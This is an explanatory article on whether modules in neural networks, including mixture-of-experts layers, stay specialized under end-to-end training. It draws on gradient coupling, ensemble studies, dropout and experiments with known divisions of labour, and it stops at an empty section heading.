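# Whether modules stay specialized when a neural network is trained end to end

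## What modules, specialization and end-to-end training are

A modular neural network is made up of modules, which are parts that each have their own adjustable numbers (parameters) and defined points where signals enter and leave. Engineers build networks this way because a module can take less computation to run than the whole network, or be easier to replace or understand. They usually also hope that each module will specialize in a different job. The most common way to train such a network is end to end, which means updating all the modules together. It is an open question whether modules stay specialized under this training.

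Suppose a company builds an assistant for laboratory scientists from three networks. A language part turns an English question into an internal signal, a biology part adds facts about genes and proteins, and a code part writes the script that analyses the data. At first, the division of labour is clear. The company then connects the parts and trains them together on thousands of questions paired with good answers, correcting all three after every mistake. The assistant still has three parts after training, and the biology part may still do only biology. Or some of the biology may have moved into the language part, while the code part may have come to work only with this particular biology part.

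### One error signal for every part

Training needs a measure of error, called the loss. A language model predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and its loss at each position is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. The loss is near zero when p is close to 1 and grows as p falls. The gradient of the loss has one entry per parameter, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter alone increased a little. Training changes each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats this on new examples.

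Backpropagation is the method that computes the gradient. It starts at the output and works backwards with the chain rule of calculus. Write the language, biology and code parts as f, g and h, so that the assistant's output is y = h(g(f(x))). For the biology part's parameters θ, the gradient is a product:

∂L/∂θ = ∂L/∂y · ∂h/∂g · ∂g/∂θ

The middle factor belongs to the code part, so the correction that reaches the biology part depends on how the code part responds to its input at that moment. Training moves the biology part toward whatever output lowers the final loss, which may or may not be better biology. End-to-end joint training applies this procedure to the whole system, using gradients from one loss on the final output to update all modules together. Nothing in this procedure refers to biology, code or language. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022) point out in *Is a Modular Architecture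 Enough?* that the designer of a standard modular system supplies the modules and relies on backpropagation through the whole system to find the specialization.

### Separate wiring and separate work

The word "modular" has no settled meaning. The survey *Modularity in Deep Learning* (2023) lists five properties that people associate with it: modules can be replaced, combined or reused, they depend little on one another, and they have specialized functions. Most writers use the word for only one or two of these.

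For joint training the distinction that counts is between wiring and work. Structural modularity is separation in the wiring: dense connections inside a part, few between parts. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, measure it with a standard score, Q. For two equal modules with every internal connection present and a fraction p of the possible connections between them,

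Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p))

The score, Q, runs from 0, when every neuron connects to every other, to 0.5, when no connections link the two modules. It is about 0.41 when one in ten of the possible connections between the modules is present. Q can be computed from the wiring before training starts. Functional specialization means that different parts of the network do different jobs. It can be seen only in what the trained network does, and Béna and Goodman found in small networks that a high Q does not guarantee it.

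Modules can also stand in different arrangements. In a serial arrangement, such as the laboratory assistant, each module's output is the next one's input. In a parallel arrangement several modules take the same input and the network combines their outputs:

y = Σₘ pₘ(x) fₘ(x)

Here fₘ(x) is the output of module m, and pₘ(x) is the weight that module gets for input x. Pfeiffer, Ruder and colleagues (2023), in *Modular Deep Learning*, distinguish soft routing from hard routing. In soft routing, every module gets some weight and the network blends their outputs. In hard routing, most weights are exactly zero, so the network runs only a few selected modules. Soft routing suits ordinary gradient descent but requires running every module on every input. Hard routing needs less computation, and Pfeiffer and colleagues think it favours specialization, but it is harder to train.

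### The mixture-of-experts layer

Many of the largest language models contain parallel modules of the selected kind. These models are transformers: networks that turn each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and pass the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, which lets a position draw on earlier positions, and a feed-forward step, which processes each position on its own. A mixture-of-experts layer keeps the attention step and replaces the single feed-forward network with many parallel ones, the experts, plus a router, a small learned function that decides which experts process each token. For a token whose current list of numbers is x, the feed-forward step then goes like this:

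1. The router, usually a single matrix W, computes one score per expert, s = Wx.
2. A softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one: pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ).
3. The layer keeps the k experts with the highest weights (top-k selection) and skips the others. Call the kept set K.
4. The layer runs the experts in K, multiplies each output by its weight and adds the results. Some designs also have shared experts, which process every token whatever the router's scores, and the layer adds their outputs too.

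Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, write the whole as

y = Σ_{i∈K} pᵢ Eᵢ(x) + Σⱼ Sⱼ(x)

where E stands for the routed experts and S for the shared ones. The first sum is the general form above, with the weight set to zero for every expert outside K. With four experts, scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 give softmax weights of about 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. If k is 2, the layer runs the first two experts and never computes the others.

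*When Are Experts Misrouted?* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes layers that select experts first and apply the softmax only to the selected experts' scores, which in this example would give 0.73 and 0.27. The Chinese model Kimi K3 uses no softmax. According to *GC-MoE K3* (2026), its router maps each score separately to the range from 0 to 1 with a sigmoid function, adds a correction for each expert when it selects, and then normalizes the sigmoid scores of the selected experts.

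The number of experts has grown fast. *OLMoE* (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, 2024) describes a small open model with 64 experts per layer, 8 of them active for each token. Its 16 layers have 1,024 experts in total, and each token passes through 128 of them. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists 16 of 896 routed experts per token, plus two shared ones, for Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were released in November 2026. A Meta model from October 2026 selects 8 of 256 and has no shared expert.

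In ordinary training, nobody assigns experts a subject, despite their name. There is no single place to look for a biology expert, because each layer has its own experts and router. The layers run in series, so an expert in the tenth layer works on the combined output of everything before it.

Much of the model also lies outside the routed experts. Every token uses the embeddings, the attention layers, the routers and any shared experts. Yoon and colleagues show that the prediction loss on one token sends a gradient only to the routed experts that ran for it, but the common parts get a gradient from every token, whatever its subject. (Training usually also adds load balancing, which pushes tokens to spread evenly over the experts.) So even if the experts divided the work perfectly, we still wouldn't know how much biology the attention layers hold.

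### Three tests of specialization

Calling a module "the biology expert" can mean that it handles biology inputs, that the model needs it for biology, or that it can do biology without the other modules, and each meaning requires a different test.

The usage test checks which inputs activate a module. It is easy to run, since it only requires passing text of known origin through the model and counting activations. Muennighoff and colleagues measure the share of a domain's tokens that reach a given expert, where a domain is a recognisable subject or source such as biology or code. With 8 of 64 experts active, an even spread would send 12.5 percent of any domain's tokens to each expert, so a share of 40 percent would stand out. The share of an expert's tokens that come from a domain can also be measured, but it depends on how much of the test text belongs to that domain. Usage counts establish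 the effect of deleting an expert only when they are zero, because if no biology token ever reaches an expert, deleting it cannot hurt the model on biology.

In the removal test, researchers remove a module and check what the system can no longer do. Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, used this test to find out whether usage predicts importance. In three open models, they took 200 token positions at a time and ranked the active experts by a routine statistic, such as how often the router selects each expert. They then replaced the top-ranked expert's output with zero, did the same for the bottom-ranked one, and compared how much the loss rose at that position. None of the four statistics they tried reliably identified the expert whose removal raised the loss more, at any layer they tested.

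Redundancy explains much of this. Engmann and colleagues removed the seven highest-weighted of the eight active experts in Muennighoff and colleagues' model, at one token position in one layer at a time. In five of the first ten layers, this raised the average loss by less than 0.083, which is equivalent to cutting the probability of the right token by at most about 8 percent. In the last layer, it raised the loss by 0.431, a cut of about 35 percent. Deleting an expert at every position and layer could do more harm.

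Some deletions do affect a model's predictions. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports on a model that had to continue the sentence "The patient was diagnosed with a serious". Disabling one expert cut the probability of "brain" from 15.6 to 3.9 percent. This result comes from a single prompt and does not by itself show that the expert specializes in medicine. To show that, the same deletion would also have to leave predictions on other subjects unchanged.

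The isolation test measures whether a module, or a group of modules, still works without the rest. Wang and colleagues ran it on a standard mixture-of-experts model with 128 experts per layer. For each subject area of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, they kept the experts most relevant to that subject and discarded the others. The score fell by about 10 percentage points with a quarter of the experts left, and by about 15 with an eighth left. The attention layers and embeddings stayed in place, so the test isolated the remaining experts only from the discarded ones, not from the rest of the model.

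A module can specialize and still fail when used without the others. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) compares two ways of training image classifiers, and one of them, dense training, produces specialized modules that depend on each other. This is called co-adaptation, where modules adjust to each other's particular behavior until each works only alongside the others.

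Isolation is also the hardest of the tests to run fairly. Béna and Goodman (2021) note in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* that a part that has always had outside input will probably fail alone without some retraining, but retraining changes what is being tested. They first tried retraining only the connections from a module to its output. On their simple digit recognition task, this worked very well even when the module was random and untrained, so the score was uninformative until they passed the module's output through a bottleneck of five neurons.

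A made-up example shows how much the tests can disagree. A text has 100,000 tokens, of which 42,500 are biology, 2,000 are arithmetic and 55,500 are other things. In one layer, the router sends 10,000 of the text's tokens to expert 12, of which 8,500 are biology, 1,000 are arithmetic and 500 are other things.

| | Biology | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Share of expert 12's tokens | 85% | 10% |
| Share of the subject's tokens that reach expert 12 | 20% | 50% |
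| Accuracy of the whole model | 80% | 90% |
| Accuracy without expert 12 | 74% | 58% |
| Accuracy with expert 12 as the only expert in its layer | 45% | 40% |

Someone who labels experts by their inputs would label expert 12 "biology", yet deleting it lowers the biology score by 6 points and the arithmetic score by 32. One possible explanation is that biology texts contain many doses, concentrations and cell counts, so expert 12 became good at numbers and arithmetic came to depend on it. Biology itself may be spread over many experts, so the model loses little of it without expert 12, and expert 12 could not handle the subject alone. The second row of the table gives some sign of arithmetic's dependence, since half of all arithmetic passes through the expert, but the first row gives none. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) offers a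 similar hypothesis for real models, that distinct pieces of knowledge may share the parameters of one expert.

These differences matter in practice to people who want to build AI from narrow components. The maker of the laboratory assistant might want to sell a version without the biology part, so that customers get help with code but not with pathogens. That requires a biology part that passes the removal test and remaining parts that pass the isolation test. If joint training has moved some of the biology into the language part, the cut-down version still contains it. The maker might also want to repair the code part without rechecking everything else, which requires parts that have not adapted to one another's quirks. A diagram with three labelled boxes cannot show that these requirements are met, and neither can a count of which tokens went to which part.

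## How a shared training signal makes modules depend on one another

When several modules contribute to one output and training scores only that output, the correction to each module depends on what all the others produce. The simplest case is a parallel arrangement whose output is a single number. Module i produces oᵢ, the network blends the outputs into y = Σᵢ pᵢoᵢ, and the loss is the squared distance from the target d:

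E = (d − y)²

The chain rule gives the gradient on module i's output:

∂E/∂oᵢ = −2pᵢ(d − y)

The bracketed term is the error of the whole network. It is the same for every module, so two modules with equal weights get identical corrections even if one is right and the other is wrong.

Suppose the target is 1 and two modules, each with a weight of one half, produce 1 and 0. The blend is 0.5, so the gradient of the squared error with respect to each output is −2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = −0.5. A step of size 1, applied directly to the outputs, raises both by 0.5, to 1.5 and 0.5. The blend is now 1 and the loss is zero, but the first module, which was correct, is now wrong. Further training on this example will not correct it, because the gradient is zero when the loss is zero. Outputs of 101 and −99 would also give zero loss.

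Improving one module can then make the whole system worse. If an engineer replaces the second module with one that correctly outputs 1, the blend rises to 1.25. Hinton's lecture notes, *Mixtures of Experts*, use a drawing to show the same problem. Averaging can push a predictor away from the target, because each predictor has to make up for the combined error of the others.

Mixture-of-experts layers in language models also output a weighted sum of the selected experts' outputs, so the gradient on each selected expert's output is that expert's weight times the same vector, ∂L/∂y. Selection limits how many experts are coupled at once, but experts that run together still receive a correction for their joint result.

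### Scoring each expert separately

Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues (1991), in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, described this coupling and proposed a way around it. They observed that the blended error makes experts cooperate, which tends to produce solutions that use many experts for every case. They wanted one expert per case, so they changed the error. In their version a gating network, the forerunner of the router, picks a single expert at random with probability pᵢ, and the error is the average over those picks:

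E = Σᵢ pᵢ(d − oᵢ)²

∂E/∂oᵢ = −2pᵢ(d − oᵢ)

The bracket now contains the expert's own error. In the example, the first module gets no correction and the second gets a gradient of −1, so both outputs are 1 after one step.

This alone would make both modules good at the same thing. Specialization comes from the gate, which learns at the same time. According to Hinton's notes, the gradient on the gate's score for expert i is pᵢ[(d − oᵢ)² − E], where E is the weighted average error, so an expert gains weight on a case whenever its error is below that average. At the start of the example, the average error is 0.5. The gradient is −0.25 on the first expert's score and +0.25 on the second's, and one step of size 1 raises the first expert's weight from 0.5 to about 0.62. The larger weight gives the first expert a larger share of the training on similar cases, so small early differences grow.

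The experts are still partly coupled, because a change in one can lead the gate to shift weight among the others. But Jacobs and colleagues point out that such a shift cannot reverse the direction of another expert's correction, so an expert whose output is too low is always corrected upward.

For their experiments they used a third error function, which worked better. It treats each expert's output as the centre of a bell curve and takes the negative logarithm of the probability that the whole mixture gives to the target (leaving out a constant):

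E = −log Σᵢ pᵢ exp(−½(d − oᵢ)²)

∂E/∂oᵢ = −hᵢ(d − oᵢ), with hᵢ = pᵢ exp(−½(d − oᵢ)²) / Σⱼ pⱼ exp(−½(d − oⱼ)²)

The factor hᵢ is the probability that expert i produced the answer, calculated once the answer is known. It matters most early in training, when every expert is bad. If two experts with equal weights miss the target by 2 and by 3, the simpler competitive error gives them corrections of 2 and 3, so the worse expert learns faster on this case. Under the log-likelihood error, h is about 0.92 for the better expert and 0.08 for the worse one, so the corrections are about 1.85 and 0.23, and the better expert does most of the learning on this case.

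Applied to the first example (target 1, outputs 1 and 0, equal weights, one step of size 1), the three errors compare as follows:

| Error function | Change to module 1 | Change to module 2 | New outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blended | +0.5 | +0.5 | 1.5 and 0.5 |
| Competitive | 0 | +1 | 1 and 1 |
| Log-likelihood | 0 | +0.38 | 1 and 0.38 |

Jacobs and colleagues tested the method on a small problem, using two sound frequencies to distinguish four vowels in recordings of 75 speakers. Mixtures of four or eight very simple experts got 90 percent right on new speakers. Single networks of about the same size did equally well but needed roughly twice as many passes through the data. The vowels form two easily confused pairs, and different experts learned to handle different pairs. In every run, though, all but two or three experts ended up with a weight of practically zero. This is an early example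 of what researchers now call collapse, in which some modules go unused while others handle several tasks.

The competitive error is hard to use in today's language models. It compares each expert's output with a target, but an expert in the middle of a deep network has no target of its own, because the only target is the next token, which is compared with the network's final output. Scoring each expert individually would require running the rest of the network once per expert.

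### Between independent and joint training

Ensembles make it possible to measure the coupling directly. An ensemble is a group of networks that all learn the same task and whose outputs are averaged, so researchers can train the same networks either separately or together and compare the results. Webb, Reynolds and colleagues (2019), in *To Ensemble or Not Ensemble*, moved between the two in small steps, with a setting λ:

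L = (1 − λ) × (average loss of the individual networks) + λ × (loss of the ensemble)

At λ = 0 each network trains alone, and at λ = 1 this is end-to-end joint training.

The two losses differ by exactly one quantity, which is how much the networks disagree. For squared error and M networks with equal weights, this "ambiguity decomposition" is

(d − y)² = (1/M) Σᵢ (d − oᵢ)² − (1/M) Σᵢ (oᵢ − y)²

The left side is the ensemble's loss, the first term on the right is the average individual loss, and the last term is the disagreement. In the worked example, 0.25 = 0.5 − 0.25 before the step and 0 = 0.25 − 0.25 after it. Substituting the equation into the formula for L gives the average individual loss minus λ times the disagreement. Webb and colleagues worked with classifiers, for which the same relation holds if the squared differences are replaced by the KL divergence, a measure of how far one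 probability distribution is from another.

So joint training gives full credit for disagreement, whether it is useful or not. Webb and colleagues' gradient for a single network is proportional to

(1 − λ) × (its own prediction) + λ × (the ensemble's prediction) − target

At λ = 1 the first term vanishes, so a network's own error affects its correction only through the average. At any lower value the first term still pulls each network toward the right answer, but the pull can be very weak. In the paper's analysis of the loss near a solution, the curvature that corrects individual networks is (1 − λ) times the curvature that keeps the average correct, so at λ = 0.99 it is a hundred times smaller.

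Whether joint training helped or hurt depended on how capable the individual networks were. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, Webb and colleagues trained ensembles of DenseNets, an image-recognition design that was close to the state of the art at the time. The test error rates, in percent, were:

| | 16 small networks | 8 medium networks | 4 large networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent (λ = 0) | 25.0 | 19.9 | 17.8 |
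| λ = 0.5 | 23.5 | 20.0 | 18.8 |
| λ = 0.9 | 25.9 | 22.4 | 20.3 |
| Joint (λ = 1) | 29.6 | 25.7 | 22.1 |

Tiny networks gave the opposite result. On a set of clothing images, 256 networks with four hidden units each had an error rate of 16.3 percent when trained independently and 10.3 percent at λ = 0.95. Fully joint training was only slightly worse than λ = 0.95. A single network with the same total number of parameters reached 10.2 percent. Four hidden units are too few for the task, so these networks benefit greatly from working as parts of one larger network. In a third experiment, with 16 convolutional networks per ensemble, the best value of λ fell steadily as the networks grew from 70,000 to 1.2 million parameters.

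In the jointly trained DenseNets, one network ended up performing well and all the others badly, which Webb and colleagues call model dominance. In every trial, the network with the lowest error after three passes through the data was the dominant one at the end. In their account, one network that fits the data closely can lower the ensemble's loss by itself, and the other networks' parameters then hardly move from their starting values. Those other networks resemble the unused vowel experts, although here no gate cut off their training signal.

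When networks were removed at random from the ensemble of 256, the independently trained version lost little accuracy, while the jointly trained version lost accuracy quickly. The ensemble trained at λ = 0.99 was as accurate as the jointly trained one when complete, and it kept that accuracy with more than half of its networks missing. Because the architecture and data were the same in all three cases, this is unusually clear evidence that the dependence comes from the loss, and that even a small amount of individual scoring can remove much of it.

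### Errors that cancel

In *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*, Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, with eight network designs. Independent training gave higher accuracy than joint training for all eight. The smallest gap was about 4 percentage points (73.1 against 68.9 percent, for an ensemble of three ResNet-34 networks) and the largest was nearly 14.

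Jeffares and colleagues start their explanation from the disagreement term. Suppose each network predicts some common value f plus its own offset cⱼ. The ensemble's loss depends only on the average offset, so offsets of +50 and −50 give the same ensemble loss as offsets of zero. The individual losses and the disagreement both become very large, but the increases cancel. Training the networks independently would drive the offsets to zero. Jeffares and colleagues call the result learner collusion. The name is a metaphor, since the networks exchange no information and the offsets are a by-product of gradient descent on the shared loss.

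They looked for three signs of it in ensembles of small networks trained on four tables of numerical data:

- Disagreement should become excessive. It stayed low for most mixtures of the two losses and shot up close to fully joint training, often to well above the ensemble's own squared error.
- Much of the disagreement should consist of constant offsets. Subtracting each network's average offset, which leaves the ensemble's prediction unchanged, typically removed about half of it.
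- The networks should need each other. Removing a random 20 to 60 percent of them raised the error much more in jointly trained ensembles than in the others.

Joint training does worse even when an ensemble averages probabilities, which gives each network a different gradient. People once attributed its poor results to identical gradients, which the networks get when the ensemble averages raw scores. Jeffares and colleagues reject this as the main cause because joint training does worse in both cases.

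On one of the four datasets, a set of Facebook posts, the disagreement grew but the test error hardly changed. Jeffares and colleagues think that a single input carried almost all the useful information, so real diversity could add little. Modules can therefore become heavily dependent on each other without any visible loss of accuracy until one is missing, and testing only the complete system can fail to reveal this.

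All the networks in the ensemble experiments had the same task from the start, so the results are about dependence and give little evidence on whether specialists keep their specialties. The ensemble weights were also fixed. In a mixture-of-experts layer, an expert's partners change from token to token, which ought to make fixed cancelling offsets less useful, but these experiments did not test that. The specialized modules in the densely trained image classifiers of *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* also relied on each other, so the dependence is not limited to ensembles.

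### Modules in series

When modules run in series, as in the laboratory assistant, the correction to an early module passes through all the later ones. If the later modules are untrained, that correction is nearly meaningless, and they meanwhile have to learn from the early module's meaningless output.

Glasmachers (2017) showed in *Limits of End-to-End Learning* that training even simple modules together can greatly slow learning. Each module had only 94 weights and had to reproduce one of ten symbols after passing it through a layer of four units. One module learned this easily, but training time grew roughly tenfold with each module added to the chain. With five modules, eight of ten runs failed to finish within a billion gradient computations.

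Glasmachers then put the same modules on top of a standard network for reading handwritten digits, which was about 99.3 percent accurate by itself. With one extra module, accuracy was still nearly 99 percent. With two, only three runs in ten learned to recognise all the digits, and with four, no part of the system learned anything. When the digit network started with well-tuned filters, training did not destroy them, but the extra modules still failed to learn.

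A third system had to plan five moves for a robot on a small grid. One module predicted the effect of each move and the other chose the moves. Trained together, they solved the task in 47 of 100 runs. In the other runs, the robot only turned on the spot, which avoided penalties. Each module learned flawlessly when the other was already trained or unnecessary. The two modules did not share one loss, because the predictor learned from what happened to the robot. They still depended on each other, partly through the data, because the predictor saw only the places that the chosen moves led to. The quality of those choices in turn depended on the predictions.

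Glasmachers concludes that a module can learn if the others are trained and frozen, so that further training leaves their parameters unchanged. He admits that his examples are "somewhat contrived", and end-to-end training has since done well. *Training Deep Architectures Without End-to-End Backpropagation* (Duan and Príncipe, 2021) notes that improvements such as residual connections, which help gradients flow through a network, have made it possible to train networks with thousands of layers. Complete breakdown is therefore a poor prediction for modern systems. His other point, that joint training does not assign modules the roles their designer intended, has held up better.

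Even when joint training succeeds, it can leave neighbouring layers closely fitted to each other. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, trained an eight-layer image classifier on 500 ImageNet classes. They then froze the first few layers, replaced the layers above with random ones, and retrained these upper layers on the same images. A good solution existed, since the discarded layers had reached the original accuracy of 62.5 percent. The retrained network matched that accuracy when one or two layers were kept, but fell short when three to six were kept, most of all with four or five. When the kept layers could learn too, the shortfall disappeared.

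Yosinski and colleagues take this as evidence of "fragile co-adapted features", whose interactions the upper layers could not relearn on their own. How much performance dropped depended on where the network was cut. However, these were ordinary layers, and nobody had designed the cut points as boundaries between modules.

Freezing one part made learning possible in Glasmachers's systems but harder in those of Yosinski and colleagues, probably because of what the frozen parts had learned. Glasmachers's frozen modules each did a complete job that could be defined without reference to the other module, such as predicting a robot's next position. Yosinski and colleagues' frozen lower layers had learned whatever suited a particular set of upper layers, which had since been removed.

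Later work supports this reading. Duan and Príncipe survey methods that train each module on its own goal, without passing gradients between modules. One such method attaches a small temporary classifier to a module's output and trains the module to make that classifier accurate. On ImageNet, a 19-layer network trained as two modules in a related way reached 70.8 percent accuracy, compared with 69.7 percent for end-to-end training. An 11-layer network trained in three-layer modules reached 67.6 percent, compared with 67.9 percent for end-to-end training. So joint training is not always necessary for good accuracy, at least in image classification.

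But giving modules separate goals does not guarantee that they will divide the task sensibly. Duan, Yu and Príncipe (2020), in *Modularizing Deep Learning via Pairwise Learning With Kernels*, trained the first module of an image classifier to separate images of different classes, froze it, and then trained the output module. With ten labelled images for this second stage, the classifier got 94.88 percent right, compared with 94.93 percent when they used all 50,000 labels. The first module had evidently learned nearly everything needed to tell the classes apart, so the output module had little left to learn.

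### Dropout

*Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues, 2012) introduced dropout, the best-known early remedy for co-adaptation. Dropout works on single units, which are far smaller than modules. On each training example, it leaves out each hidden unit with a probability of one half, so a unit cannot depend on any particular other unit to correct its mistakes. After training, all units are active, and their outgoing weights are halved because twice as many units are active as during training.

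Dropout improved accuracy by a large margin for the time. On 10,000 handwritten test digits, the best published result for a standard network without extra tricks was 160 errors. Dropout cut this to about 130, and to about 110 when it also left out a fifth of the input pixels. On ImageNet, it lowered a single network's error rate from 48.6 to 42.4 percent. The evidence that dropout reduced co-adaptation was less direct. Hinton and colleagues compared pictures of what the units had learned, which looked like simple pen strokes with dropout and were hard to interpret without it.

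Webb and colleagues likened their ensembles at λ = 0.99 to networks trained with dropout, since both keep working when parts are missing. For squared error, their mixed loss is equivalent to leaving out whole networks at random during training, but they found that this equivalence does not extend to classifiers.

Random dropout makes units depend less on one another, but it may also discourage them from specializing. If only one unit does a certain job, that unit is missing on half of the training examples, so training favours spreading the job over several units. Hinton and colleagues suggested making the chance of leaving a unit out a learned function of the input, which they compared to a mixture of experts. A unit could then be left out for most inputs and specialize in the rest.

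## Experiments in which the right division of labour is known

It is hard to tell whether modules have divided a real task correctly, because nobody knows the correct way to divide language or vision. Several groups have therefore built artificial tasks out of separate parts, so that they know in advance what each module should do. They train a modular network on the whole task and compare its division of labour with the intended one.

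### As many modules as rules

Mittal and colleagues trained about 20,000 networks on tasks of this kind. Each task consists of a set of rules. In the simplest version, an example contains two random numbers, x₁ and x₂, and a label c for the rule that applies. The correct answer is

y = α_c x₁ + β_c x₂

where every rule has its own fixed α and β. Suppose rule 1 has α = 2 and β = −1, and rule 2 has α = 0.5 and β = 3. For the inputs 1 and 2, the answer is 0 under rule 1 and 6.5 under rule 2. The network receives the label together with the numbers, so it never has to guess which rule applies. Some networks had to predict y itself, and others only whether it was positive. Two harder versions used sequences, one for modules built from attention and one for recurrent modules, which update an internal state at each step.

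The number of modules always equalled the number of rules, so a perfect division gives each module one rule. Mittal and colleagues compared four models with roughly the same number of parameters:

- Monolithic is a single network that takes the numbers and the label and has no modules.
- In Modular, every module computes an answer and a confidence score. The model turns the scores into weights and outputs the weighted sum of the answers.
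- Modular-op (for "operation only") works in the same way, except that the weights depend only on the rule label, so the two numbers cannot influence the choice of module.
- In GT-Modular (for "ground truth"), the experimenters fix the weights. Module 3 gets a weight of 1 when rule 3 applies and 0 otherwise, and training only has to fill in what each module computes.

Mittal and colleagues prove that, with enough capacity, each model on this list can compute everything that the models below it can. Modular and Modular-op could therefore have reached the same perfect division of labour as GT-Modular, and if they did not, the cause lies in the training.

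The tasks had between 2 and 32 rules. Each setting included five model sizes, five random sets of rules and five training runs per set. GT-Modular did best in 61 percent of the comparisons, Modular-op in 21 percent, Monolithic in 11 percent and Modular in 7 percent. When only Modular and Monolithic were compared, Modular did better 60 percent of the time, often by a small margin. GT-Modular also learned faster. Its lead was largest with many rules. With only a few, the monolithic network often did about as well as the modular ones and sometimes better.

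A good division of labour was available and improved performance, but end-to-end training did not find it. Modular-op weighted its modules using only the rule label, yet it became only slightly more specialized than Modular, so irrelevant inputs explain little of the failure. Both models blend their modules' outputs, and the resulting coupling is a plausible cause, but the experiment cannot confirm this because it had no version that scored modules separately.

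### Measuring collapse and specialization

A modular system can fail by leaving modules idle or by failing to give them distinct jobs, and Mittal and colleagues measure the two problems separately. Let R be the number of rules, all equally common, and p(m) the average weight of module m over all examples. If the modules share the work evenly, every p(m) is 1/R. Average collapse adds up how far the underused modules fall short of that:

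C_A = R/(R − 1) · Σₘ max(0, 1/R − p(m))

Worst-case collapse considers only the least used module:

C_W = 1 − R · minₘ p(m)

Their main measure of specialization uses mutual information, I(m; r), which expresses how well one can infer the rule r from the module m in use:

S = 1 − I(m; r) / log R, where I(m; r) = Σ p(m, r) log [p(m, r) / (p(m) p(r))]

They call S inverse mutual information. On all three measures, 0 is the best score and 1 the worst.

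The paper illustrates collapse with four rules, a third module that never activates and a fourth that covers two rules. If the first two modules each handle one rule, the average weights are 1/4, 1/4, 0 and 1/2. Average collapse is then 4/3 × 1/4, or about 0.33. Worst-case collapse is 1 − 4 × 0 = 1. The mutual information is 1.5 bits out of a possible 2, so S is 1 − 1.5/2 = 0.25. The same formulas give the following scores for other patterns:

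| Pattern with four rules and four modules | Average collapse | Worst-case collapse | Inverse mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| One module for each rule | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One idle module, one covering two rules | 0.33 | 1 | 0.25 |
| All modules weighted equally on every rule | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| One module for all rules | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The third pattern has no collapse at all, since every module is equally busy, but it has no specialization either.

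Two other measures, alignment and adaptation, check the same thing. Alignment compares the weights for each rule with the closest possible one-to-one assignment of modules to rules. Adaptation measures whether the use of the modules changes to match when the rules occur at different frequencies. Suppose the four rules now make up 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of the data. In the example with the idle module, the modules get 40, 30, 0 and 30 percent of the weight. Sorted by size, the two lists differ by 10 points in two places, which gives an adaptation score of 0.2.

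On the specialization measures, the end-to-end models did better than random weights but far worse than GT-Modular. Collapse and poor specialization both increased with the number of rules. These tests all measure usage, so they don't show what the system could do without a given module. When outputs are blended, a module with a weight of 0.3 might be contributing part of the answer or cancelling another module's error.

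### Two modules and two digits

In Mittal and colleagues' tasks, the modules worked in parallel and never exchanged signals. Béna and Goodman studied modules that had to communicate, and varied the number of connections between them.

The system has two modules, each a small recurrent network that receives an image of one handwritten digit. If the digits are both odd or both even, the correct output is the first digit, and otherwise it is the second. For 0 and 3, the answer is 3. The task seems ideal for specialization because each module can recognise its own digit alone and needs only one bit from the other module, which is whether the other digit is odd or even.

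To measure specialization, Béna and Goodman froze the trained modules and trained a separate small network to identify each digit from one module's activity. They rescaled the accuracy so that chance (10 percent) became 0 and perfect accuracy became 1. A module's specialization is the rescaled accuracy for one digit minus the rescaled accuracy for the other. If the small network identifies the module's own digit 91 percent of the time and the other digit 46 percent of the time, the rescaled accuracies are 0.9 and 0.4, and the specialization is 0.5. They found a similar pattern when they deleted modules and when they measured correlations in the modules' activity.

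With 25 neurons per module, specialization was weak even when the structural modularity score Q was above 0.4, meaning that fewer than about 11 percent of the possible connections between the modules were present. It rose sharply only as Q approached its maximum of 0.5. In 2021 experiments with 100 neurons per module, Béna and Goodman found that specialization began to rise on two of three measures only when Q exceeded 0.49, or less than 1 percent of the possible connections. On the third measure, which used weight masks, it rose substantially from a Q of about 0.4. In modules of this size, 1 percent is still 100 connections in each direction, though the task needs only one bit.

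The effect of scarce resources depended on the modules' inputs. When each module received only its own digit, the number of connections between the modules affected specialization most, because the other digit could reach a module only through those connections. When both modules received both images, specialization was lower overall and module size mattered most. The modules divided the work once each was too small to recognise both digits on its own.

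Specialization also depended on the environment. It fell when Béna and Goodman raised the probability that the two digits were the same, which made one digit a good clue to the other. It rose when they replaced the digits with letters and drew each module's letters from a separate set, so that a module gained less from learning to read the other's input.

The modules also specialized more when they shared an output layer than when each had its own output and the more confident one decided the answer. With separate outputs, one module often made most of the decisions and therefore had to identify both digits. Béna and Goodman point out that this is arguably also a division of labour, with one module deciding and the other giving context, though their measures do not capture it.

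Specialization changed even while a network processed a single example. When the modules had many connections between them, it dropped as soon as they began to communicate. When the digits appeared at random times, a module whose own digit had not yet appeared started to specialize in the other one. A single measurement at the end of processing would miss these changes.

A separate readout network may find a digit in a module's activity even if the module makes no use of it, so these scores could understate how well the modules had divided the work. In another experiment, though, a task with cleanly separable parts was also not enough to produce specialization. *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization* (2025) describes recurrent networks that had to remember two independent streams of information. The networks developed mixed responses to both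 streams unless training also minimized the mutual information between two groups of units.

### Different functions and repeated functions

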